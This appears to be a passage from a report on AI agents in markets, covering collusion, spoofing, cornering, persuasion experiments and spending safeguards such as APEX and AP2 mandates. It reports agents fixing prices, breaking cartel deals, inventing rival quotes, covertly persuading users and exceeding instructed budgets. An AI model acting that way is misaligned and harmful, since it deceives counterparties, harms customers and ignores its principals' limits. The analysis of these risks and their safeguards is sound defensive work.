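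More recent models still collude on prices. The testing company Andon Labs runs a simulation in which agents operate competing vending machines. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts the company's February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than earlier models. However, its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that the later Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

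Agents often break these deals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 such deals, GPT two and Kimi one. Opus 5 once noted that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar schemes.

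Broken deals give customers some protection, but not reliably. Tacit collusion lasted much longer in Lee's experiment, where 19 of the 20 all-Claude markets settled on nearly constant prices. Lee also cites a study of real petrol stations in Germany, where profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted an older kind of pricing software, but not when only one did.

### Cornering a supply

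A buyer corners a market when it acquires so much of a scarce supply that others have to trade with it. Suppose ten machine hours are for sale this evening at $5 each, and ten agents each need one. An hour is worth $30 to six of them and $10 to the other four. A speculator's agent buys all ten hours for $50 before the others act. It could resell all ten at $10 for $100, but it earns more by selling only six at $30, for $180. Its profit is $130, and four hours go unused that would have been worth a total of $40 to the remaining agents.

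A speculator trying to corner the market in machine time needs to act quickly and needs the supply to stay fixed. If another data centre can offer more hours at $5, the speculator has to buy those too or sell at a loss. If the first seller raises its price as its stock shrinks, the last few hours may cost more than the speculator can resell them for. Machine time also expires, so the speculator can't wait for a better price. Forecasts are even harder to corner, because the seller can make another copy unless it has agreed to an exclusive sale.

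No experiment here shows an agent successfully cornering a market, but Fable 5 proposed a related plan in the vending simulation. It would become a competitor's wholesaler in order to dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs quotes it describing "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Supplying a rival is legal and can benefit both sides, but it becomes a problem if the rival has nowhere else to buy.

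### Misleading orders and offers

Spoofing means placing an order to influence the price, without intending to fill it. For example, an agent wants to sell ten machine hours while buyers are bidding $5 an hour. It posts an order to buy 500 hours at $4.90. Other agents take this as a surge in demand and raise their bids to $6. The agent sells its ten hours for $10 more than it would have earned otherwise, then cancels the large order. If somebody accepts that order before it is cancelled, the agent has to buy 500 hours for $2,450.

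Trading software can learn to spoof without being told to cheat. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a program that learned by trial and error, with profit as its only goal, began to spoof when it could place and cancel orders freely. In another simulation, a model that generates orders learned to disguise its spoofing as ordinary buying and selling for small margins. These programs were specialised traders, so the results don't show how often a general-purpose agent would spoof.

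Markets where many agents run on similar models may be easier to manipulate. The survey *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) warns that an attacker who knows how the agents tend to react could use fake news or a false price signal to make them all buy or sell at once.

Even a genuine offer can distort a negotiation. In the double auctions of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer pulled later ones towards it, including the other side's opening offers, which had no need to follow it. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that a camera generally sold for more when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, and for less when the buyer made the first offer. An agent can therefore profit from opening with an extreme price that it doesn't expect anyone to accept.

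Some agents lie about competing offers. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 also invented quotes. A supplier could ask to see the rival quote, ideally signed by the other distributor.

### Market rules that limit manipulation

A platform can remove the advantage of the top position by listing sellers in random order. This is fair to sellers but does little for buyers, because an agent that always takes the first option would then choose at random. It also loses a useful ranking if the best matches would otherwise come first. A reasonable compromise is to pick a short list by relevance and shuffle only that. Operators can protect themselves by having the agent choose twice, with the order reversed the second time, and referring the purchase to a person if the choices differ.

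The remedy for first-offer bias is a waiting period like that of a batch auction. The platform collects offers for, say, 30 seconds, then shows them all together in random order. Delaying every message by the same amount would not work, because the fastest seller's offer would still arrive first. The US stock exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, but it does so to protect traders from faster rivals, not to help them compare offers. The wait needs to be long enough to include slower sellers but short enough that offers don't go out of date. Aldridge describes the same trade-off in batch auctions, where the total cost is lowest at some intermediate interval.

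A seller can limit its losses to a bidding ring by setting a reserve price, below which it will not sell. With a reserve of $7 in the earlier example, the ring pays $7 instead of $4, which cuts the seller's loss from $5 to $2. But if no bidder had valued the hour above $6, it would have gone unsold. The seller also needs a good estimate of what the hour is worth. A ring that has held prices down for months will also have lowered any reserve based on those prices.

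Platforms can also limit what bidders see. Sealed bids and hidden names make it harder to find partners for a ring and to identify a member who breaks the agreement. But a ring member that expected to pay $4 and has to pay $9 will still know that somebody broke it. Keppo and colleagues' result suggests that restricting sellers' access to rivals' past prices could weaken tacit collusion. But customers need to see current prices, and a seller could pose as a customer to collect them. Hiding past bids also deprives honest buyers of evidence about what an item is worth, which matters most when they are at risk of the winner's curse.

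Hiding orders makes spoofing pointless, since nobody can react to an order they can't see. If the platform wants to keep orders visible, it can require each one to stay open for a minimum time or charge a fee for cancelling. Both measures also penalise honest agents whose plans change. Preventing cornering requires a cap on how much one buyer can hold. In the machine-hour example, a cap of two hours would have left eight for everyone else. The cap has to apply to the owner rather than the account, or the speculator could open five accounts and buy all ten hours.

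A platform might also try to forbid collusion in the agents' instructions, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. In simulated markets where pairs of agents chose how much to produce, *Institutional AI* (2026) found that a written ban did not reduce collusion, while a separate system that enforced the rules did. But Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion. Agents on a real platform belong to many principals, and the platform can't rely on every principal to include such an instruction.

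The platform may have a financial reason not to act. If agents favour the top of the page, the platform can charge more for that position, and sellers can add persuasive wording to gain more from it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates this and finds that the two tactics reinforce each other without any agreement between the platform and the sellers. The simulation assumes that agents care far more about position than about price or quality, which fits the most biased models better than the strongest current ones. Where that assumption holds, a platform would lose some income by shuffling its listings.

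## How spending becomes influence

Spending gives a buyer influence only when it changes what other people decide. In the earlier example of a property developer whose agent buys up advertising and consultants before a planning vote, the influence belongs to the developer, who set the goal and owns the money. An agent could in principle also gain influence for goals that nobody gave it, such as keeping itself running. The purchases might look the same, but a court can fine a developer, whereas somebody has to notice and stop an agent pursuing its own goals.

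### Profits that buy better information

Information is worth more to a buyer with more money at stake, but it usually costs every buyer the same. Suppose a market report costs $500 a year and raises the return on an investment from 5% to 7%. An agent investing $100,000 would gain $2,000 a year from the report, so it buys it. An agent investing $1,000 would gain only $20, so it doesn't buy the report. If both reinvest their profits, the larger agent's capital grows from 100 times the smaller one's to about 117 times over ten years.

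*Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes a version of this loop in which a dominant firm uses its private data to build more capable agents, which improve its services and attract more users, who generate more data. Rivals would find this version harder to break because a smaller firm could buy the $500 report once it had enough capital, but it can't buy data that the owner won't sell.

The loop weakens if each extra report adds less than the last, or if so many investors buy the same report that it no longer gives anyone an advantage. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents with lower search costs and better information could make sellers compete harder, which would leave less profit to reinvest.

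### Two simulated labour markets

The closest tests of whether early success compounds come from simulated markets in which AI agents compete for work. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, describe a market called AI-Work. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or gives up that round's income to train a skill. Clients can't see skill directly, so the platform ranks bids by the agent's public reputation and its price:

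score ∝ *q*^0.6 × *x*^−0.4

Here *q* is the agent's reputation for that type of job, from 0 to 1, and *x* is its bid as a share of the client's budget. By this formula, an established agent with a reputation of 0.8 can charge about twice as much as a newcomer with a reputation of 0.5 for the same job and still get the same score.

Software can also do several jobs at once, so an agent with a good reputation can accept every job it wins. Chiu and colleagues measured the resulting concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one participant has everything. The coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types, because agents could build reputations in different specialties. These figures come from simple programs that acted at random, not from language models.

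Eight language models and two agents with fixed strategies competed for jobs over 100 rounds. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 did best, with about 15% and 14% of the market, compared with an equal share of 10%. Each agent could take at most three of the 16 jobs in a round, or about 19%. GPT-OSS-120B won mainly by bidding low. Both leaders trained in fewer than 3% of rounds, so reinvestment doesn't explain their success.

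In *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), 25 agents running on five small or low-cost models hired one another for real tasks, such as data analysis, through sealed bids. The buyer had to pay at least half the winning bid and decided whether to pay the rest after inspecting the work. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest.

Trade made wealth more equal. After 24 rounds, the Gini coefficient for wealth was 0.33, compared with 0.42 when agents did their own tasks. Trade also became less concentrated over time. However, all the agents started with the same amount of money, and the measure counts a rich agent's copy as a separate participant. If one owner kept both the agent and its copy, wealth would be more concentrated than the coefficient shows.

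| Change to the rules | Simulation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 64 types of job instead of one | AI-Work | Gini coefficient fell from 0.70 to 0.24 |
| Agents see past winning prices | AI-Work | Winning bids fell from 71% to 61% of the client's budget |
| Pay depends on quality | AI-Work | Clients' average benefit score rose from 0.31 to 0.66 |
| Agents see which model family they are trading with | Diagon | Trade between families fell sharply, with no improvement in quality or wealth |
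| Market replaces poor agents six times as fast | Diagon | Quality and wealth both fell |

The two simulations show that platform rules can affect how concentrated work and wealth become. They don't show that a rich agent gains power outside the market, because neither lets agents spend their earnings on information or on influencing people.

### Becoming the main buyer

A large customer can influence a seller by threatening to leave. Suppose a traffic consultant earns $200,000 a year, and the developer's agent asks her to turn down $40,000 of work for residents who oppose its project. If she refuses, she loses the developer's business but can replace part of it. Her loss is

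*sR*(1 − *r*)

where *R* is her income, *s* is the developer's share of it and *r* is the fraction of the lost work that she can replace. If the developer provides 60% of her income and she can replace a quarter of that, refusing costs her $90,000, so she has a financial reason to agree. If the developer provides only 10%, refusing costs her $15,000 and she can afford to take the residents' work.

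This kind of pressure works best on sellers who have specialised in serving one customer. A seller of weather forecasts is harder to pressure because it can sell copies to anyone. There is no documented case of an AI agent gaining this power over a seller by buying from it. In the vending-machine simulation, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it as a supplier, not as a customer.

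A company could also gain power over sellers without owning the money its agents spend. Hadfield and Koh note that agents could affect prices by recommending products selectively. Suppose one company's shopping assistant accounts for 40% of a retailer's sales, buying for a million different people. The company can cut the retailer's sales by changing how the assistant ranks products, even though no single customer has any power over the retailer. But users might leave if they noticed worse recommendations.

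### Paying people to act or speak

Hiring people gives an agent access to things that software lacks. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) points out that people can contribute legal standing, trusted relationships and a physical presence to a group of agents, perhaps without knowing what the group is doing. For example, the developer's agent could pay 40 residents $50 each to praise the project at a council hearing. This would cost $2,000 and make the project appear to have broad local support, provided the councillors believed the speakers were volunteers.

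Secrecy gets harder as more people take part. If each of the 40 residents independently has a 2% chance of revealing the payment, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Disclosure could turn the councillors against the project.

RentAHuman's bounties for fake social media activity show some demand for paid speech, but not that anyone saw the resulting posts or changed their mind.

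### Paying for access to people who can be persuaded

An agent can also do the persuading itself if it can get people to talk to it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text for about 14 minutes. One group of persuaders was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further.

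The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI systems replied almost instantly and wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were poor at noticing false ones.

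Another of the experiments measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

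These participants had agreed to a paid conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in ordinary use, with 3,160 people using a general-purpose chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

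The covert arguments moved support for a basic income by 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from no change, although a more sensitive attitude scale showed a slight effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

The covert version failed partly because basic income seldom came up. About 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered an argument, even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage economic discussions. But people whose usual conversations gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded, so rarity doesn't fully explain the failure. The covert passages were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

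Timing also explains some of the gap, because the survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people who had an opening for a covert argument in the day before the survey, the effect on the attitude scale was about three times the overall covert effect, but still less than a third of the open conversation's. Covert persuasion also led users to see the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

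### What bought attention is worth

The two studies suggest that an agent should pay far more for a person's willing attention to one long conversation than for weeks of chances to slip in a remark. The difficulty is getting people to start the conversation. If an advertisement costs *a* per viewer, a fraction *q* of viewers start a conversation and a fraction *e* of those change their minds, then

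cost per person persuaded = *a* / (*qe*)

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough value for *q* of 0.9%, because advertising to 8,253 people led to only 73 conversations. If the advertisement costs 10 cents per viewer and each conversation is as effective as the open one in Velez and colleagues' experiment, a conversation costs about $11 and each changed mind about $54. A perfectly persuasive agent would cut the cost per changed mind by a factor of about five, while getting every viewer to talk would cut it by a factor of more than a hundred.

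Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter with AI costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. They used older Claude models, which were about as persuasive as human campaign videos, so the estimate may be out of date. They found traditional methods much easier to scale.

In a small election, the number of people willing to talk might limit an agent more than its budget. In a town with 5,000 voters, an advertisement that reached everyone once would lead to about 44 conversations and nine changed minds. The agent could instead pay people to talk, as researchers do. At $5 per conversation, each changed mind would cost about $24. But people who sign up for $5 may not be typical voters, and they would know that somebody was paying for their attention. If the effect faded as much as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, each person still persuaded months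 later would cost about seven times as much.

Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. The richest companies and governments could get the best systems, or developers could decide which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to them. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local campaigns compete with richer rivals.

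### Agents with money of their own

The best-known case of an AI agent acquiring assets is Truth Terminal, a chatbot on X that the researcher Andy Ayrey built from an open Llama model. In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it about 0.87 Bitcoin as a grant. The Daily Dot reported that it was unclear whether or how the chatbot was using its wallet. Traders then created a cryptocurrency token called GOAT, inspired by the chatbot's posts. Truth Terminal's share of the tokens became worth more than $1 million, according to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire*, took the episode as a sign of how strange an economy of agents might become.

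People made most of the important decisions. Andreessen offered the grant, traders created and promoted the token, and Ayrey told CIP that he chooses among the model's possible outputs. Telegrafi's *A guy who made millions from cryptocurrencies is now trying to become a person* reports that the chatbot can't post without him. If it is about to post something terrible, such as a call for an uprising, Ayrey generates alternatives. In this case, attention also produced the money rather than money producing the attention.

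Some agents have written about wanting financial independence. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that about 18% of posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were about tokens, trading and profit. One agent wrote that it hoped to be the first to pay its own server bills. But *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traced the site's most striking story, that its agents were becoming conscious, mainly to human influence, so posts like these are weak evidence that an agent has goals of its own.

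It is also hard to tell whether an agent controls its money. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) examined AI investment projects and could not confirm that trades took place without a person's approval, even in the four with public wallet addresses. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that a wallet lets an agent pay automatically, but its operator can still shut down the model or the computers it runs on.

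*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that agents that can acquire, manage and spend resources are a new class of system, and that governance should prepare for them now. To use money for its own ends, such an agent would need to earn more than it costs to run, and its operator would have to be unable or unwilling to stop it. None of these cases meets both conditions, and none involves an agent buying votes. RentAHuman's bounties for social media follows are closer to buying influence, but it is unclear whether people or software posted them.

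### Caps on market share

Capping how much of a market a buyer can control can help prevent it from becoming dominant. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends that no agent, owner or group of agents hold an outsized share of power and computing resources. It suggests taxing excessive accumulation and investigating anyone who seems to be seeking too much power. AI-Work's limit of three jobs per agent is a simple cap.

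A cap on an agent's share of a market needs a sensible definition of that market. An agent that buys 1% of a country's advertising could still buy 80% of the advertising in one town during the week before a vote. A cap measured over a small area and a short period would prevent this, but it could also stop a hospital from hiring the only toxicologist nearby. Exemptions for such cases would give other buyers a reason to claim exemptions too.

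An owner can also evade a limit by dividing its purchases among several identities or by having its agents stay just below the limit. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose secret triggers that change over time, as in some financial audits. This would make evasion harder, but an honest buyer would not know how much it could buy, and a platform could use secret rules to punish customers it disliked. A public cap with random inspections would be fairer, although inspectors would still have to find out who owned each agent.

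### Separating agent markets from the wider economy

Another proposal would limit what agents can do with the money they earn. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al.) describes a partly separated market in which agents trade with each other in their own currency. Regulated exchanges, perhaps with human oversight, would convert between that currency and ordinary money. An agent could then earn a million tokens by selling data to other agents, but it could not spend them directly on political advertising. The separation would also make it harder for a crash among agents to spread to the rest of the economy.

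A market's permeability is its openness to the wider economy. A completely separate market would be useless, because people want agents to book real hotels and buy real goods. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls the difficulty this creates the leakage problem, because every connection that makes the market useful is also a way for harm to get out. Requiring human approval at each connection might not be enough, since agents could overwhelm or manipulate the approvers, and waiting for approval might make the market too slow to compete.

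Agents could also use barter to get around the limits on a separate currency. If the exchange lets an agent convert only $1,000 of tokens a month, the agent could still buy computing time with tokens and offer it to someone in return for speaking at a council hearing. To stop this, the rules would have to cover gifts and services as well as currency.

Coordination is probably the greatest obstacle. Tomašev and colleagues stress that no single actor controls permeability, because it results from everyone's choices. A platform that blocks ordinary money loses business to one that accepts it, so each has a reason to stay open even if all would be safer with some separation. A government could impose the same rule on every platform in its territory, but agents can easily buy from abroad. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people or agents might capture the central institutions. An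 exchange that decides which agents can spend money in the outside world would be an obvious target.

### Whether competition and ownership law are enough

A simpler view is that agents need no special limits on concentration. An agent's money belongs to a person or company, which is already subject to competition, fraud and election law. If one buyer treats sellers badly, others can offer better terms, and agents make those offers easier to find. Some evidence supports this view: trade reduced inequality in Diagon, covert persuasion had little effect, and people steered or could stop the agents that supposedly had their own money.

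Competition can correct a bad deal only if people notice that it is bad. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair, so they had little reason to switch. Ownership law has a similar weakness, because a court needs to know whose money an agent spent to apply it. Ownership law also determines who owns an asset but does not limit how much one person can own, which competition law covers.

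For ordinary purchases, these are reasons to improve existing rules and make owners easier to identify, not to build a separate economy. A buyer has little power over suppliers who have other customers, and rivals can usually buy the same information. The case for extra limits is stronger where money buys public opinion, because competition between buyers doesn't protect the people making the decision. If two rival developers both pay residents to speak at the hearing, the residents earn more, but the councillors still don't learn what the residents really think.

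## Budget limits and spending authority

A spending limit is a simple safeguard against an agent that buys badly, because nobody has to judge whether each purchase is wise. A principal can set several kinds of limit, but none covers every risk. The table gives examples for the farm cooperative's agent.

| Kind of limit | Example | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Per purchase | No forecast above 1 cent | Buy thousands of forecasts |
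| Cumulative | $50 for the whole task | Spend all $50 in the first minute |
| Per period | $2 a day | Spend $60 in a month |
| By payee | Three approved suppliers | Overpay an approved supplier |
| By category | Weather data only | Buy useless weather data |
| Approval threshold | A person approves anything above $20 | Make many purchases of $19 |

Most principals will need a combination of limits, which can still leave gaps. If an agent may pay each of five suppliers $20 a week, it can spend $100 a week. Approving a sixth supplier raises the total to $120, even though nobody has changed the $20 limit. The payment provider Dakota therefore lets a customer add a payee only if the agent also has an overall limit on either the total amount or the number of payments.

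An agent can also overcommit its budget if it ignores scheduled payments. Suppose an agent with a $100 limit has spent $60 and scheduled another $30. It has $10 left, but counting only past spending would give $40. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)* describes a tool that subtracts both amounts. Without such a tool, an over-budget payment might go unnoticed until its due date, when the system blocks it and the supplier goes unpaid.

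### Instructions and enforced limits

A principal can write a spending limit into the agent's instructions or build it into payment software that the agent can't change. An agent built on a language model may misread or ignore its instructions, but the software blocks any payment above the limit, whatever the agent has decided.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, nine models bargained with one another over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The buyer's instructions included "Do not exceed this budget under any circumstances", and the seller's instructions ruled out selling below cost. The table shows how often each model agreed to a deal that broke its limit.

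| Model | Went over budget as buyer | Sold below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

These averages understate the problem for people with little money. The experiment used five budgets for each product, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. No buyer overspent with either of the two largest budgets. Across the other three, Qwen2.5-7B went over budget about 20% of the time and o4-mini about 5%. The smallest budget couldn't cover the seller's cost, so the buyer should have walked away.

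All nine models are now old, but later tests still find violations. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that existing models acting as buyers sometimes exceeded their budgets to force a deal. The team trained a buyer based on Qwen3-30B, rewarding it for savings and heavily penalising offers above its budget. The trained buyer saved more than models over ten times its size. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models. The strongest ones reliably closed deals when a deal was possible, but differed in how well they kept to price limits and other rules.

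In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), the least reliable frontier model sold below its cost limit in 38.3% of negotiations. A smaller model did so in 7.5% of negotiations before it was trained for the task and in none of 256 afterwards. Its true failure rate after training could still be about 1%, and at that rate an agent that makes thousands of purchases could break its limit many times.

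Training reduces budget violations but is no substitute for an enforced limit. The limit works only if the software that enforces it also controls the payment key or card, and the agent has no other way to pay. The simplest version is a prepaid wallet that contains only the budget.

Telling an agent its limit can also weaken its bargaining. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, some buyers with budgets above the retail price paid more than retail, often after revealing their budget when the seller asked. The average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budget levels and was smallest for the largest budget. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since a buyer with a small budget can only accept a low price. But a principal could give the agent a lower target price and keep the real limit in the payment software. The principal would then need to approve any good deal above the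 target.

### Checking a payment before it settles

Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, built a payment system that applies spending limits before settlement. It adapts the request-and-pay sequence of x402 to bank payments like those of UPI, India's instant payment network. Once the agent has a price, it submits the price to the payment system, which makes two checks:

*a* ≤ *M*

*S* + *a* ≤ *B*

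Here *a* is the price, *M* is the maximum for one purchase, *S* is what the agent has already spent that day and *B* is the daily budget. If the payment passes both checks, the system records it and gives the agent a single-use token that it can exchange for the data. If either check fails, the system blocks the payment and returns the reason.

Because the system accepts a payment only when the new total is at most *B*, accepted payments can never add up to more than *B* in one day:

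Σ *cᵢ* ≤ *B*

where *cᵢ* is the cost of accepted payment *i*. The guarantee holds however badly the agent chooses, provided that every payment goes through the check and the running total is correct.

The tests used a limit of $10 per purchase and $100 per day. In an ordinary run of 20 requests at $10 each, the system accepted ten and blocked ten, so the agent spent $100 instead of the $200 it spent without limits. In a run of 15 requests designed to overspend, the limits cut spending from $150 to $100. Across six scenarios, total spending fell 27.3%, from $550 to $400. The total exceeded $100 because each scenario had its own budget. The percentage is a poor guide to savings elsewhere because it depends on how many requests the experimenters sent after the budget ran out.

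The checks added little delay. Across all six scenarios, requests took an average of 477 milliseconds with the limits and 442 without them. In the ordinary run, requests were faster with the limits, at 87 milliseconds against 107, partly because blocked requests end early. But Uddin and colleagues used a single database and simulated the bank, so they did not test a busy system spread over many computers. Such a system needs to check and update the agent's total spending in one step. Suppose an agent has spent $95 of its $100 limit, and two computers each receive a $5 request at the same moment. If both read the total before either updates it, both will approve their payments and the agent will spend $105.

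A daily budget allows more spending than it might seem to. An agent with a $100 daily budget could spend $100 just before midnight and another $100 just after, and $3,000 over a 30-day month. A principal who can't afford that needs a monthly limit too.

APEX accepts requests in the order they arrive, without considering which matter most. Ideally, according to Uddin and colleagues, it would choose the set of requests with the greatest total value that fits the budget. If ten requests worth $11 each use up the budget in the morning, APEX will block an afternoon request that costs $10 and is worth $200. Advertising software reduces this problem by spreading its spending over the day. An agent could similarly reserve part of its budget, but it would have to predict what it will need later.

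### Google's payment mandates

APEX can limit only the payments that pass through it. A principal whose agent shops in many places needs limits that different merchants and payment companies can check. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. As of November 2026, the current version is 0.2.

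AP2 uses two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. An open mandate of either kind sets conditions for a future purchase, while a closed one authorises one specific purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how these mandates work together when the user is away.

Suppose the cooperative's manager wants the agent to replace a broken pump sensor for at most $200. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate that lists two suitable sensors and three merchants. It also drafts an open payment mandate with the $200 maximum and the card to use. The manager reviews the conditions on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software instead of a language model, approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and leaves. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use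 them.

The agent later finds one of the sensors for $180. The merchant signs the exact basket and price, and the agent signs closed checkout and payment mandates for that basket. It presents these with the open mandates, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the checks as follows:

| Who checks | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The closed checkout mandate matches the basket it signed, and the open one allows these items and this merchant |
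| Credential provider, which supplies the card or other payment details, and the card network if there is one | The closed payment mandate meets every condition in the open one, such as the maximum price |
| Merchant's payment processor | The payment details are valid for this particular basket |

Each party must run its checks in deterministic code, even if it uses a language model to talk to the agent. If the manager is present, they approve the closed mandates directly, so open ones are unnecessary.

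If the maximum is $200 and the cheapest sensor costs $210, the agent can't complete the purchase by itself. The merchant or credential provider can return an error that sends the purchase to the manager for approval, so the maximum also serves as an approval threshold.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the other available conditions, including approved payees, a range of dates, how often the agent may reuse the mandate and a total budget. For a repeated purchase, the credential provider adds the new payment to earlier ones under the same mandate and rejects the new payment if the sum exceeds the budget. Each mandate has a separate budget, so two $1,000 mandates allow $2,000 of spending. The standard conditions do not include categories such as "weather data", so the user has to list acceptable products individually, although developers can add new types of condition.

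AP2 also limits what a seller learns about the buyer's budget. The agent must show each party only the conditions that party needs, and the maximum price is in the payment mandate, not the checkout mandate that goes to the merchant. The agent can still mention its limit while bargaining, as some agents did in *The Automated but Risky Game*.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* claims that the checks strictly limit the worst financial outcome even if the agent chooses badly. A valid signature shows what the user authorised but does not show that the agent chose well. The conditions protect the user only if they are filled in, and because the agent drafts them, a busy manager might approve a mandate that has no maximum price or allows any merchant. Confusion over units can also make the limit wrong. The documentation defines the maximum price in cents, but one of its examples uses 100.50,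 which looks like dollars. If a developer enters 20,000 to mean $200, but the software checking the mandate reads it as dollars, the limit becomes $20,000.

There is little evidence of how well users fill in mandates in practice. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) studied version 0.2, released in April 2026. They built their own test system because they could find no complete public deployment.

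### Limiting wrong payments in a batch

A limit on total spending does not help when an agent pays the right amount to the wrong people. This can happen if a principal approves several versions of a payment plan and the payment system can't tell which one is current. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an ordinary case from an audit of the City University of New York, which lost $544 through a duplicate payment because someone cashed the original cheque before the university had stopped it.

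Suppose an agent has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves an original recipient and one alternative for each payment, but allows at most one of the four payments to go to its alternative. The payer later decides that the payment of 12 should go to its alternative. The payments fall due before the payment system can verify this decision, so the system has to accept any plan that fits the original approval.

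The payer could cap the total amount that goes to alternative recipients, but the cap would have to be at least 12 to allow the correct payment of 12 to an alternative. A faulty agent could then send the 12 to the original recipient and all three payments of 4 to alternatives, so all 24 units would go to the wrong people.

ActWithin instead limits how many payments can go to alternative recipients, in this case to one. The faulty agent could still send the 12 to its original recipient and one payment of 4 to an alternative, but the other two payments would have to go to the right people. The worst possible loss falls from 24 units to 16. No rule can reduce it further without blocking an approved plan, because the payer approved a plan that changes only one of the payments of 4.

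More generally, suppose the payer allows up to *q* changes of recipient and the amounts stay the same. If the batch has at least 2*q* payments, then under ActWithin at most the sum of the 2*q* largest payments can go to the wrong people. The improvement over an amount cap depends on the mix of payments. When a quarter of the recipients can change, the improvement is at most one third, which the example above achieves. When all payments are equal, or when at least half the recipients can change, the two rules perform equally well.

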